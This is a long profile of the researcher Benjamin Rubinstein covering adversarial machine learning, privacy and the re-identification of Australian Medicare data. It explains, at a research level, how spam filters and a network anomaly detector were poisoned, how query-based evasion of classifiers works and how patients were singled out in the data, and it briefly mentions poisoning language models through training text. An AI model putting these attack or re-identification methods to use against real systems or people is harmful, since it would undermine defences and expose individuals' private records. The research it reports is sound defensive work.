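# Benjamin Rubinstein: from a Berkeley doctorate to a professorship at the University of Melbourne

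## Education, posts and awards

Benjamin I. P. Rubinstein is an Australian computer scientist who studies attacks on machine learning systems, defences against them, and what these systems and published datasets reveal about individuals. He received his doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2010, worked at Microsoft Research and then briefly at IBM, and joined the University of Melbourne in 2013. He is now Deputy Dean (Research) in the university's Faculty of Engineering and Information Technology, according to his staff profile, *Prof Ben Rubinstein*, which includes publications from 2026.

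Rubinstein matters to AI security partly because he came to it early. His entry in dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, lists three papers from 2008 on the security of learning systems, when the targets were systems such as spam filters and network monitors. In 2011 he co-wrote a paper called *Adversarial machine learning*, which is now the field's name. By 2025 he was working on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and on whether an attack planted through training examples in one language carries over to others. He also put record-matching software into Microsoft products. With Chris Culnane and Vanessa Teague, he re-identified people in a public release of Australian Medicare data, which Rubinstein ranks among the largest privacy breaches in the country's history.

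### What adversarial machine learning studies

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate email. Programmers can write the sorting rules by hand, or they can use machine learning, in which an algorithm works out the rules from training data, a collection of examples whose correct categories are already known.

Suppose there are n examples, written as pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ). Each x describes an email, perhaps by counting the words in it, and each y is the correct label. The algorithm searches a family of rules for a rule f that gets as few examples wrong as it can, meaning that f(xᵢ) rarely differs from yᵢ. Engineers then run f on new, unlabelled emails.

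A rule that fits old emails should work on new ones if both come from the same source and are statistically similar, which is the usual mathematical assumption. Spammers have good reason to break that assumption. Adversarial machine learning is the study of how an opponent can manipulate a learning system and how to make the system resist.

In a poisoning attack, an opponent who can reach the training data tampers with the pairs before the algorithm runs, so that the resulting f doesn't work as intended. In an evasion attack, the opponent doesn't change f but alters an input x, for instance by rewording a spam message, until the finished classifier gets it wrong. The two attacks require different kinds of access. Poisoning is feasible when a filter retrains itself on the mail it receives, since anyone can send mail. Evasion is easier if the attacker knows something about f, which they may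 be able to learn by sending test messages and seeing which get through.

Attackers can target estimators as well as classifiers. The Australian Institute of Policy and Science's 2016 award citation, *Dr Benjamin Rubinstein*, describes the field as the study of how someone could manipulate learning algorithms and statistical estimators, and which algorithms best withstand tampering with data. The average is a simple estimator. A single false number, if large enough, can shift the average of a thousand numbers by any amount, but it hardly moves the median (the middle value). Much of the work on defences is a search for methods that behave more like the median without giving up too much accuracy on genuine data.

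Rubinstein argues that attacks are worth studying because defenders otherwise learn about them too late. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Benjamin Rubinstein*, a profile for general readers, he says it would be good to know "what the malware writers are going to do next" and which malware is likely to pass the filters. In *Cyber crime casts an evil net*, a 2016 interview in the University of Melbourne Magazine, he gave the underlying reason, which is that an attacker needs only one way in while the defender has to guard everything. He was talking about computer security in general, but the imbalance is at least as bad for a classifier, because its designers can test it on only a finite set of inputs and an attacker can pick any other.

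### Degrees

Rubinstein's first degrees are from Melbourne. The fullest set of dates comes from *Benjamin Rubinstein*, a profile on Coursalytics, a commercial site that sells executive courses. It lists a science degree and an engineering degree with first-class honours between 1999 and 2002, a period as a visiting scholar at Stanford in 2000, a Master of Computer Science in 2003–04, and the Berkeley PhD from 2004 to 2010.

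A third-party site is not an ideal source for these dates, but other sources support most of them. The University of Melbourne Magazine also gives 2002 as the year he finished the two bachelor's degrees, and dblp also dates the doctoral dissertation to 2010. The exception is the master's, which the magazine dates to 2009. Both years are probably right. The University of Melbourne classes the degree as a research master's, which ends in a thesis, so he may well have done most of the work before leaving for California and received the degree years later.

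His earliest papers were outside security. In 2001, as an undergraduate, he published a paper alone on designing circuits for quantum computers with genetic programming, a technique that breeds candidate designs through mutation and selection. In 2003 he and five co-authors wrote about machine learning for microarrays, chips that measure the activity of thousands of genes at once. Two of those co-authors, Marimuthu Palaniswami and Kotagiri Ramamohanarao, wrote with him again after he returned to Melbourne.

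At Berkeley he began with theory, including a 2006 paper with his adviser, Peter Bartlett, on mathematical limits on how often a learning algorithm errs. His security papers start in 2008, and his dissertation, *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, combined the two interests. A Siebel Scholars profile from his student years, *Benjamin Rubinstein*, lists Anthony Joseph's group, Dawn Song and Intel Research Berkeley as his other collaborators. It also lists him as president of the computer science graduate students' association and a founding member of its industry liaison committee.

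### Industry laboratories

It is unclear how long Rubinstein spent in industry. In *Professor Ben Rubinstein*, a first-person biography for the national mathematics and statistics research centre ACEMS, he counts four years at the American research laboratories of Yahoo!, Intel, Google and Microsoft, followed by a brief spell at IBM's Australian laboratory. *Nominee Director Prof. Ben Rubinstein*, a board biography from the Building 4.0 CRC, a research centre for the construction industry, includes IBM in the four years. Both totals are longer than the roughly three years between his PhD and his Melbourne job.

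Full-time employment accounts for those three years. Coursalytics lists him as a Researcher at Microsoft from 2010 to 2013 and then as a Research Staff Member at IBM in 2013, with nothing between the doctorate and Microsoft. Rubinstein uses "full-time Researcher" only for his Microsoft job. His time at Yahoo!, Intel and Google therefore almost certainly fell during the doctorate, as internships or similar work. Adding those months to his time at Microsoft would explain the four years.

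The evidence for Yahoo! is the strongest. By the time of the Siebel Scholars profile, he had co-authored a patent submission with Yahoo! Research on bidding for online advertisements, and in 2009 he published a paper on the same subject with Arpita Ghosh, Sergei Vassilvitskii and Martin Zinkevich. He also worked with researchers at Intel's Berkeley laboratory as a student, though it is unclear on what terms. Rubinstein and AIPS both list Google among his former laboratories, without a year or a project. He probably worked there during his doctorate, because that is the only period left open.

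At Microsoft Research Silicon Valley he worked on record linkage, which means deciding which records in different databases refer to the same person or thing. The resulting systems were used in the Bing search engine and the Xbox 360 console. His job at IBM was short, and there is little record of it. A 2013 workshop paper on balancing privacy and usefulness in open health data probably comes from that job, since its four co-authors appear nowhere else in his bibliography. If so, he was thinking about the risks of open health data about three years before the Medicare release.

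### Melbourne

Rubinstein joined Melbourne's Department of Computing and Information Systems in 2013 as a senior lecturer, the rank below associate professor in the Australian system. According to Coursalytics, he still held that rank in 2016. He became an associate professor in 2018 and a professor in 2021.

Rubinstein signed two policy submissions on proposed data-sharing legislation as associate professor. The first, *Data Sharing and Release Legislation Issues Paper Consultation Response* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2018), argued in July 2018 that nobody can securely de-identify a person's detailed record and keep most of its scientific value. The second, *Data Sharing and Release* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2019), followed in October 2019.

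From 2015 Rubinstein was an associate investigator at ACEMS and a fellow of the Centre for Business Analytics at Melbourne Business School. In 2020 and 2021 he was Associate Dean (Research) in the engineering and IT faculty, and he co-led the artificial intelligence group in the School of Computing and Information Systems. The heading of his Coursalytics profile places an associate deanship at the business school, but the biography below it places the post in the engineering faculty, so the heading looks like a mix-up of two appointments.

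Rubinstein later became deputy dean. Thas Nirmalathas held the same office before becoming the faculty's interim dean in January 2024, according to the University of Melbourne's *Professor Thas Nirmalathas appointed Dean of Faculty of Engineering and Information Technology*, but this does not establish when Rubinstein took over. The Building 4.0 CRC biography lists a second title, Professor in AI Safety, which is a broader field than most of his research covers. AI safety usually includes harm that a system causes without an attacker, whereas most of his work assumes an opponent who is trying to make the system fail or to extract private information from it.

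The University of Melbourne credits Rubinstein with 147 scholarly works and 29 projects. In his ACEMS biography, he says he has won $4.68 million in competitive funding since arriving in 2013, $2.26 million of it as the lead researcher. These figures are undated, but a nearly identical biography that lists him as associate dean for 2020–21 gives slightly smaller sums, so they are probably from 2021 or a little after. Some of his later funding has come from defence, including a 2021 grant for teams of people and software agents working on cybersecurity.

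### Awards

As a doctoral student, Rubinstein was a Siebel Scholar in the class of 2010. The scholarship supports strong graduate students at selected universities in their final year, chosen mainly for their overall record. He had earlier won two prizes for specific work. Yahoo! gave him a Key Scientific Challenge prize, an award for graduate researchers, for his research into the security of machine learning. He also won the best poster award at RAID 2008, a conference on detecting intrusions into computer networks. The poster was presumably about evading a network anomaly detector, the subject of his only entry in that year's proceedings.

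Rubinstein's first award after his return was his department's Excellence in Research Award for 2014. He then held a Discovery Early Career Researcher Award (DECRA) from 2016 to 2018. Researchers compete nationally for these fellowships, which come from the Australian Research Council, the government agency that funds much of the country's university research. The council's *Selection Report* for the 2020 round lists supporting excellent basic and applied research and advancing promising early-career researchers among the scheme's aims. The DECRA probably helped him more than the other honours listed here, because it pays for several years of research and he was promoted to associate professor before it ended.

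He also received a Young Tall Poppy Science Award in 2016. "Tall poppy" is an Australian expression for someone whose success makes them conspicuous, and it usually implies that others want to cut them down. The awards use it as praise for younger scientists who also explain their work to the public. The AIPS citation covers his work on the robustness of the AI in cyber-defences and on how analysing large datasets can reduce privacy. It also lists invited talks at Facebook and Samsung, the use of his research in the Xbox and the Firefox browser, and his seat on a committee advising government and other Australian organisations on policy.

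The most recent honours on his university profile are Best Reviewer awards from NeurIPS in 2018 and 2019. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, relies on thousands of volunteer researchers to judge submitted papers. The awards are evidence of his careful reading and his standing among colleagues, but not of the correctness of his own results.

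## Doctoral research at Berkeley on attacking and defending learning systems

Peter Bartlett, Rubinstein's adviser, is a learning theorist. Anthony Joseph and J. D. Tygar were central members of a security group that tried to break learning systems already in use.

The author lists roughly show who contributed what. Blaine Nelson, another doctoral student in the group, is first author of the papers on spam filtering and evasion. Rubinstein is first author of the papers on network monitoring and privacy, both written with Ling Huang and Nina Taft of Intel's Berkeley laboratory. Bartlett co-wrote the privacy paper and one on reactive defence, the two that use learning theory most. Adam Barth is first author of the reactive defence paper and of a study of the Firefox browser, both co-written with the security researcher Dawn Song. So the dissertation is partly group work, and Nelson deserves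 at least as much credit as Rubinstein for the spam and evasion results.

In the first part of *Secure Learning and Learning for Security*, Rubinstein studies learning systems as targets of attack. In the second part, he uses learning once to help a defender and once to help an attacker.

### Poisoning a spam filter

SpamBayes is an open-source filter that scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail. Let N_S and N_H be the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and let N_S(w) and N_H(w) be the numbers that contain the word w. The raw score is

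P(w) = N_H · N_S(w) / (N_H · N_S(w) + N_S · N_H(w)).

A score near 1 indicates spam. The filter smooths these scores, combines the most informative ones in a message, and labels the message as legitimate, unsure or spam.

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) attacked a spam filter by sending it emails full of ordinary words. Because these emails are junk, the filter trains on them as spam and raises the spam score of every word in them. Legitimate mail containing those words then starts to look like spam.

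A few attack messages are enough because they change the scores of rare words much more than those of common words. Suppose a filter is trained on 10,000 emails, half of them spam, and a rare word appears in two spam messages and eight legitimate ones. Its raw score is 0.2. If 101 attack emails contain the word, its score rises to about 0.93. A common word that appears in 200 spam messages and 800 legitimate ones also starts at 0.2, but the same number of attack emails raises its score only to 0.27. Any particular rare word is unlikely to be in the next email, but Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the email will quite likely contain several rare words.

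In the experiment, 101 attack emails made up about 1% of the training data. Each contained 90,000 common words from Usenet, an early network of discussion forums. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. In his dissertation, Rubinstein reports a 40% false positive rate for a 1% attack. At either rate, most people would switch the filter off and see all the spam.

The attack was less subtle than the 1% figure suggests, because the attack emails were enormous. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as the rest of the training data. Anyone who checked the length of incoming mail would have noticed them.

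A narrower attack aims to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who used 300 attack emails against a 5,000-message inbox and guessed 30% of the target email's words changed how the filter classified the target in 60% of cases. This percentage is rough because the test used only 20 target emails.

Both attacks assume that the victim retrains on mail from strangers and that nobody inspects the training data. Nelson and colleagues also restricted their study to attackers who couldn't forge email headers and whose messages the filter always trained on as spam.

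They tested two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), trains a small filter with and without each new message and rejects the message if accuracy drops too far. It caught every dictionary email and wrongly rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It didn't work against the narrower attack, because an email aimed at one future message has little effect on how the filter classifies the messages already in the test set. The second defence resets the filter's cut-off scores after each round of training. It kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but the filter labelled almost all spam "unsure", which made it much less useful.

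SpamBayes users read the paper, and on the project's mailing list Justin Mason suggested implementing RONI. Van Gasse (2008) replied in *interesting paper* that he already did something like it by intuition when he trained his filter by hand.

### Poisoning a network monitor

The second target was a detector for unusual traffic on a backbone network. In each time period, it records the volume of traffic on every link, which gives 54 numbers for Abilene, the network in the study. Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the few directions in which these numbers vary most. The detector treats variation along those directions as normal and raises an alarm when traffic departs too far from them.

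Suppose an attacker plans to flood one route through the network. During the training week, the attacker sends bursts of junk traffic, called chaff, along that route. This raises the route's variance, and PCA's model of normal traffic shifts towards that route, so the later flood no longer stands out. Huang and colleagues report that an attacker who could see only the traffic at the entry point raised the share of missed attacks from 3.67% to 28%, the sevenfold rise given in the dissertation, while adding 10% to average traffic on the links.

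The attack also works when spread over several weeks. The detector retrained every week and first discarded any traffic that the previous week's version had flagged. An attacker can evade this filter by starting with very little chaff and adding more each week, so that each version of the detector accepts slightly more than the last. The group called this "Boiling Frog" poisoning. When the chaff grew by 5% or 15% a week, the detector missed considerably more attacks within a few weeks. Growth of 1% a week took much longer but was harder to spot.

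Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) developed a defence for this detector in *Antidote*, using robust statistics, the study of estimators that behave more like the median than the average. PCA is vulnerable because variance depends on squared deviations, so a few large bursts can dominate it. Rubinstein describes the countermeasures in both poisoning studies as effective in the dissertation, but neither defence for the spam filter solved the problem of the targeted email.

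The network results assume an attacker who knows which detector is running and can add traffic but cannot delay or remove anyone else's. That seems realistic for someone who controls a machine at the edge of the network.

### Evasion without mapping the boundary

On evasion, the group asked how few test messages an attacker needs to find the smallest change that gets their ideal message, which the classifier blocks, past it. The size of a change might be the number of words altered, with more weight on the words the attacker most wants to keep.

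Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek posed this problem in 2005 and solved it for linear classifiers by reconstructing the boundary between blocked and allowed messages. For more complicated boundaries, the number of queries needed for reconstruction can grow exponentially with the number of features. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues found that the attacker often doesn't need to reconstruct the boundary. They reported this in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) and developed it in a longer paper, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010).

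They assume that either the blocked region or the allowed region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the region stays inside it. When the blocked region is convex and the cost of a change is the sum of the changes to each feature, the changes that cost at most C form a diamond around the original message. The diamond has two corners per feature, one for raising that feature alone and one for lowering it.

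The attacker tests the corners. If one gets through, the attacker has a working message at cost C. If the classifier blocks them all, by convexity it also blocks everything inside the diamond, so no lower-cost evasion exists. Either result narrows the range of possible minimum costs, and the attacker repeats the test with a new C. With 1,000 features and a starting range whose upper end is 1,024 times its lower end, seven rounds of at most 2,000 queries find an evasion whose cost is within 10% of the minimum. The attacker uses at most 14,000 queries in total and learns almost nothing about most of the boundary.

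Nelson and colleagues also give a version of this search that uses fewer queries. But the number of queries needed depends on how the attacker measures distance. If the blocked region is convex and the attacker uses ordinary straight-line distance, a good approximation requires exponentially many queries.

The theory assumes conditions that favor the attacker. The classifier must stay fixed, and the attacker must know which features it uses and be able to query any combination of them, including combinations that no real email would have. Thousands of similar test messages might also attract attention, but Nelson and colleagues deliberately ignored stealth because they wanted to know the worst a defender could face.

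### Releasing a classifier without exposing its training data

A trained classifier can also reveal the data it was trained on. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two categories with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible on each side. A common way to store an SVM includes some of its training examples. If an SVM trained on medical records were published in that form, it would reveal some of those records.

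Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork formalised in 2006, limits this kind of leak. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let M be a procedure that involves some randomness. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) in S).

For ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so changing one record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 10.5%, for example from 20% to 22.1%. The protection holds even against someone who already knows every other record.

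In *Learning in a Large Function Space*, Rubinstein, Bartlett and colleagues (2009) worked out how to give an SVM this guarantee. (They write β for the privacy parameter and ε for accuracy.) They first proved that replacing one training example can change the SVM's weights by at most 4LCκ√F/n in total, where n is the number of examples, F is the number of features, κ limits the size of the inputs, L is how steeply the penalty for errors rises, and C is the weight given to fitting the data. The proof uses ideas from work on algorithmic stability, which learning theorists had used to show that an algorithm will do well on new data.

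They then add random noise to each weight, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. The distribution's scale is the bound above divided by ε. The noise is large enough to hide the effect of any one example, so the noisy weights are safe to publish. Stronger privacy requires more noise, but the amount needed falls as the amount of data grows.

The published classifier's usefulness depends heavily on the amount of data. With 100 features, ε = 0.1, the standard SVM penalty and the other constants set to 1, the noise scale is 0.4 for 1,000 examples. The combined noise across all the weights would then typically be about four times as large as the largest set of weights the SVM could have produced, so the classifier would be close to useless. With 100,000 examples, the combined noise would be about 4% as large as that set of weights.

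Rubinstein and colleagues extended the method to SVMs that use infinitely many features by approximating those features with a finite random set. They also proved that no procedure can both match the ordinary SVM very closely and have a very small privacy parameter. The privacy guarantee assumes bounded inputs and covers only the release of the classifier, so it does not protect a dataset that someone leaks or publishes separately.

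### When reacting to attacks is good enough

In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) found conditions under which reacting to attacks works nearly as well as anticipating them, the approach often recommended to security managers.

They model an organisation as a graph. Each point is a state, such as "the attacker controls the web server", and each edge is a step from one state to another. The defender divides a fixed budget among the edges, and money spent on an edge makes that step more expensive for the attacker. In every round, the defender allocates the budget, and the attacker sees the allocation and chooses a path. The defender then learns which path the attacker took.

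The reactive defender starts out knowing none of the edges. After each attack, the defender shifts money towards the edges the attacker used, taking all past attacks into account so as not to overreact to the latest one. Barth and colleagues proved that the attacker's average profit against this strategy approaches the average profit against the best fixed plan, even if the planner knew the whole system in advance. With |E| edges and T attacks, the gap is at most

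B√(ln|E| / 2T) + B(ln|E| + v)/T,

where v is the average of 1/w over the edges and w measures how hard an edge is to defend. For 100 edges with w = 1, that comes to about 5% of B after 1,000 attacks. After ten attacks it is slightly more than B, which is no guarantee at all. The theorem therefore suits an organisation that faces constant minor fraud much better than one that suffers a serious break-in every few years.

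The reactive defender can also do much better than one who plans in advance. If only one of many similar-looking targets contains anything worth stealing, a planner who doesn't know which one has to spread the budget evenly, whereas the reactive defender finds out from the attacker's choices.

The result holds only if the defender can survive each attack, see how it happened, and move money between defenses without penalty. Barth and colleagues acknowledge that reacting works poorly against catastrophic attacks, because there is no next round. They also assume that more spending always makes a step in an attack proportionally harder but never blocks it completely. This assumption fits a department's annual budget better than a single software bug, which a patch can remove outright.

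### Finding security fixes in Firefox

The last study used machine learning to mount an attack. Firefox's developers put code changes, or patches, into a public repository before users receive them in an update. A patch that fixes a security hole also reveals where the hole is. The usual defence was that nobody would find the few security fixes among so many other changes. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (Barth, Li and colleagues, 2011) covers a development period with 125 security patches and 14,416 others.

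At first, finding security patches took no machine learning. Patch descriptions often included a bug number, and if that bug's page on the public bug tracker was restricted, the patch was probably a security fix. This method worked on 260 of 300 days. After attackers used it, Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, began to disguise the descriptions.

Barth and colleagues therefore ignored the descriptions. They trained an SVM on older patches whose purpose Mozilla had since disclosed, using details such as the author, file type, size of the change and time of day. Each detail reveals little alone, but together they let the SVM rank new patches by how likely they were to be security fixes. An attacker who read the two top-ranked patches each day would have known about an unfixed vulnerability for an extra 148 days out of 229.

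Disguising the patches better wouldn't have solved the problem, because an attacker who read two a day in random order would still have gained more than two months. Barth and colleagues recommended keeping security fixes private until the update is ready. Rubinstein's 2016 award citation mentions Firefox, most likely because of this research.

The 148 days are an estimate of the time available to an attacker, since nobody attacked any users. Barth and colleagues assumed that the attacker would recognise a security fix on reading it and could turn it into a working attack straight away. They didn't test whether an attack could be built that quickly, and it could take a skilled person days. On the other hand, they ran the SVM software with its default settings, and a more determined attacker could probably have ranked the patches better.

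### The field after Berkeley

The group's 2011 paper, by Huang and colleagues, grew out of an invited talk by Tygar. It sorts attacks by whether the attacker can influence the training data, what kind of failure the attacker wants, and how specific the target is. The spam attack, for example, corrupts training so that the filter blocks legitimate mail, either in general or from one sender. Most of this scheme predates Rubinstein's involvement. Marco Barreno, Nelson, Joseph, Tygar and Russell Sears published it in 2006, and Barreno, Nelson and colleagues returned to the subject without Rubinstein in *The security of machine learning* (2010). The 2011 paper added privacy attacks as a category and brought the group's case studies together.

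Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) built on this work in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. They cite the Berkeley network study as one of the few earlier poisoning papers, describe its target as a simple anomaly detection method, and attack SVMs instead.

In 2019 Joseph, Nelson, Rubinstein and Tygar published a book with Cambridge University Press, also called *Adversarial Machine Learning*. By then Nelson was at Google and Rubinstein was in Melbourne. The book's references include a 2015 paper by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy on how deep neural networks can misclassify an image after changes too small for a person to notice. By 2019 much of the field's research was of this kind.

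The Berkeley attacks are now mainly of historical interest. They succeeded against a filter that counted words and a monitor that tracked 54 numbers, and their success rates are of little use for judging current systems. But attackers can still get access to training data. Researchers now study how an attacker might poison a large language model through the text it trains on, and anyone can publish a web page as easily as they could send an email to a SpamBayes user in 2008.

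## Matching records at Microsoft and re-identifying Australian public data

Rubinstein's work at Microsoft and his later work on privacy both depend on record linkage. A search engine links records to build one catalogue of films from a dozen databases. Someone can also identify the patient in an anonymous medical record by linking it to what they already know about a person.

### Merging conflicting records at Microsoft

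A company's records often disagree even after they have been linked. For example, one bookseller lists all of a book's authors, another lists only the first, and a third gets the author wrong. In *A Bayesian Approach to Discovering Truth from Conflicting Sources for Data Integration*, Zhao, Rubinstein and colleagues (2012) developed a way to decide which details to believe without learning from hand-checked answers. Bo Zhao and Jiawei Han were at the University of Illinois, and Rubinstein and Jim Gemmell were at Microsoft.

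Their example is the cast of a Harry Potter film. IMDB lists Daniel Radcliffe, Emma Watson and Rupert Grint, Netflix lists only Radcliffe, and an unreliable site lists Radcliffe, Watson and, wrongly, Johnny Depp. A majority vote rejects Depp but also Grint, because each has only one of the three votes. Lowering the threshold to one vote accepts both.

Zhao and colleagues instead score each source in two ways. Its sensitivity is the probability that it lists a fact that is true, and its specificity is the probability that it leaves out one that is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that IMDB has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99, Netflix 0.3 and 0.99, and the bad site 0.6 and 0.5. For each actor, multiply the probabilities of what the three sources did, first assuming that the actor was in the film and then assuming the opposite:

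- Grint: 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.252 if he was, and 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.005 if he wasn't.
- Depp: 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.042 if he was, and 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.5 ≈ 0.490 if he wasn't.

If each started with even odds of having been in the film, the probability is now 98% for Grint and 8% for Depp. Netflix often leaves people out, so Grint's absence from its listing is only weak evidence that he wasn't in the film.

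Nobody knows these scores in advance, so the algorithm estimates them along with the facts. It starts with random guesses about which facts are true and works out how reliable each source would be if the guesses were right. It then uses those scores to revise the guesses, and repeats. On the film data, 50 rounds were enough.

In a hand-checked sample of 100 books, the method judged 99.5% of the claimed authors correctly, against 88% for majority voting. On the directors of 100 films it scored 89.2%, against 82.1% for voting and 85.2% for the best earlier method. The films were a hard test because Zhao and colleagues had kept only those with conflicting records. The method starts from the assumption that sources rarely invent facts, and its accuracy fell to about chance on artificial data whose sources often did.

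The film data came from Bing, which used it to show reviews and links for renting or streaming. The evidence for the Xbox 360 is weaker, since it comes from Rubinstein's biographies and his 2016 award citation.

### Winning a contest by undoing anonymity

In the winter of 2010–11, the contest site Kaggle challenged teams to predict links in a social network. The organisers released a network of 1.1 million users, with random numbers in place of names, along with 8,960 extra links, half real and half fake. Teams had to identify the real ones. During the contest, contestants learned on the forum that the network was Flickr, a photo-sharing site whose links anyone could look up.

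Arvind Narayanan, Elaine Shi and Rubinstein downloaded a large part of Flickr and matched it to the contest data. They began with the most popular accounts, which were mostly the same in both networks. For each pair of accounts, they measured how much the two sets of followers overlapped, then compared these figures by eye to match ten accounts. An algorithm then matched two accounts if enough of their neighbours already matched each other, and each new match made others easier to find.

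Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein (2011) report in *Link Prediction by De-anonymization* that re-identification covered 64.7% of the test links with 95.2% accuracy. They handled the remaining links with ordinary machine learning, partly trained on the answers they had recovered, and finished first of 119 teams. Their final entry ranked a randomly chosen real link above a randomly chosen fake one about 98% of the time, compared with 97% for the runners-up, who made only ordinary predictions.

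Narayanan and colleagues say openly that they gamed the contest to draw attention to the risk. Once they were clearly ahead, they told the organisers and offered to withdraw, but the organisers let the entry stand. No one's privacy suffered, since the links were already public. The team recommended that future contests ban the method, but doubted that organisers could enforce a ban, because a contestant could train a model on recovered answers and hide where its accuracy came from.

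### The Medicare release

On 1 August 2016, Australia's Department of Health published the medical billing records of a random 10% of people in Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague put the number at 2.9 million people, while the federal privacy regulator put it at about 2.5 million (OAIC, 2018). The records covered medical services from 1984 to 2014 and prescriptions from 2003. They contained no names or addresses. The department had also scrambled the identification numbers, grouped locations into four regions, removed very rare services, and shifted each patient's dates by up to two weeks.

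The scrambling was weak. The department had fed each doctor's provider number into a random number generator as the seed, or starting value, and mixed the output with part of the original number. A generator gives the same output every time it starts from the same seed, so anyone who identified the generator could undo the scrambling. The department had posted a partial description of the method online, and the team guessed the rest and recovered every provider number in the data. They later learned that people on Twitter had been discussing the same weakness for weeks.

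They reported it to the Australian Bureau of Statistics on 8 September, in Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2016), *Deanonymizing the Medicare Benefits Schedule (MBS) and Pharmaceutical Benefits Schedule (PBS) dataset*. The bureau told the department, which took the data down the same day. By then people had downloaded it about 1,500 times. The team's public statement, Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2016), *Understanding the maths is crucial for protecting privacy*, gives 12 September as the date they notified the department, but that may have been their first direct contact with it.

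In July 2026, the Health Department released the original disclosure and a version from 17 September under freedom of information law. It redacted the section on how to reverse the scrambling, although the team had published the general idea in 2017. In the original disclosure, the team praised the department for describing its method publicly, since secrecy would only have made the flaw harder to find. In both documents, they recommended publishing such descriptions long before releasing the data, so that outsiders could find mistakes in time.

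### Finding patients

Replacing the doctors' numbers with random ones would have fixed the first problem, but the second had no such fix because it came from the medical histories themselves. Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2017) showed in *Health Data in an Open World* that a few ordinary facts could single out a patient without any decryption.

A rough calculation with illustrative fractions shows why. Of 2.9 million people, about half are female. If one in eighty of them was born in a given year, that leaves about 18,000. Two independent facts, each true of one woman in 150, would reduce that group to about 120 and then to about one.

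The results on the real data were similar. Teague, who ran all the sensitive searches, looked for her own record. The data held 17,310 women with her year of birth, and 59 of them had given birth in the same two years as she had. Twenty-three of those lived in Victoria, but none had records that matched her children's birthdays, even allowing for the shifted dates. She wasn't in the sample, but if she had been, anyone who knew those facts could have found her record and read 30 years of her medical bills.

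More than 55,000 women in the data had a unique combination of birth year and dates of giving birth. Blurring the dates further, with shifts of up to 28 days, still left about 30,000 women unique. Shifts of up to 90 days left more than 9,000 unique, and would make the dates of little use for research on pregnancy.

The team then took facts about well-known Australians from Wikipedia and news stories. Forty-three searches produced seven unique matches, including a football captain and members of parliament. The team thought three or four of the matches were probably right, which fits the size of the sample, since about four of any 43 people should be in it. Rubinstein acknowledged the uncertainty in the University of Melbourne's *Research reveals de-identified patient data can be re-identified*, where he said there could be "a coincidental resemblance to someone who isn't included". One promising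 match, a man whose age and tuberculosis test fitted a senator's reported illness, was false. National statistics showed four such tests in the same state, month and age group.

A company could re-identify patients much more effectively with its own files. In 2014 alone, nearly 900,000 of the 2.1 million patients with records had a yearly total of Medicare benefits that was unique in the sample. A health insurer could add up its customers' claims and look for matching totals.

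### Whether patients were "reasonably identifiable"

The OAIC agreed with the team about doctors but not about patients. In March 2018 the privacy commissioner found that the department had breached three privacy principles, one of them by disclosing doctors' personal information. But Australian privacy law covers only people who are identified or "reasonably identifiable", and the commissioner decided that patients were neither, because finding one would require knowing unusual facts about them or having very detailed knowledge of their medical history. Even then, the match might be a coincidence, because 90% of people weren't in the sample.

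In their July 2018 submission on data-sharing law, Culnane and colleagues replied that this contradicted what they had shown OAIC and the department. They also argued that if the commissioner had read the law correctly, companies could already sell records like these without consent, so the law needed to be stronger.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. The commissioner asked how likely someone was to identify any given patient, and for most patients it was unlikely. The team asked what would happen to a patient whose former partner, employer or insurer went looking. That case seems more important for a privacy law, because these people have a motive. The childbirth figures also count against the claim that only unusual patients were at risk. The commissioner's point about coincidence is stronger, and the team's own false match supports it, though someone who knows the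 patient well can often check a match against further facts. The commissioner was unsure whether anyone could make data this detailed safe for public release and still keep it useful.

### The bill to make re-identification a crime

On 28 September 2016, a day before the planned announcement of the Medicare flaw, Attorney-General George Brandis said he would make it a crime to re-identify government data. According to the Parliament of Australia's committee report, his reason was that methods that were good enough to protect data in the past may fail as technology advances. The government introduced the Privacy Amendment (Re-identification Offence) Bill on 12 October, with offences that would apply retrospectively from 29 September, according to the Parliament of Australia's digest of the bill (2017).

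The bill set a maximum penalty of two years in prison and required defendants to prove that an exemption applied to them. A government spokesperson had promised that legitimate research could continue, but the bill exempted only government bodies and anyone the minister chose, not research in general. The bill may not have applied to the team, because federal privacy law apparently doesn't cover state universities.

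Fourteen of the 15 submissions to the Senate inquiry were critical of the bill, according to Rubinstein, Culnane and Teague's slides, *De-Anonymising the Australian Medicare Data Release*. The Law Council of Australia wanted the reversed burden of proof removed, and the Australian Bankers' Association worried that a bank might re-identify someone by accident. In February 2017, half the committee's members backed the bill as necessary and proportionate. The other half, the Labor and Greens senators, called it disproportionate in their dissent and objected that it ignored the agencies that had released poorly protected data.

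The bill never became law. In August 2017 a Labor senator asked Brandis why it hadn't come back for debate, and he took the question on notice.

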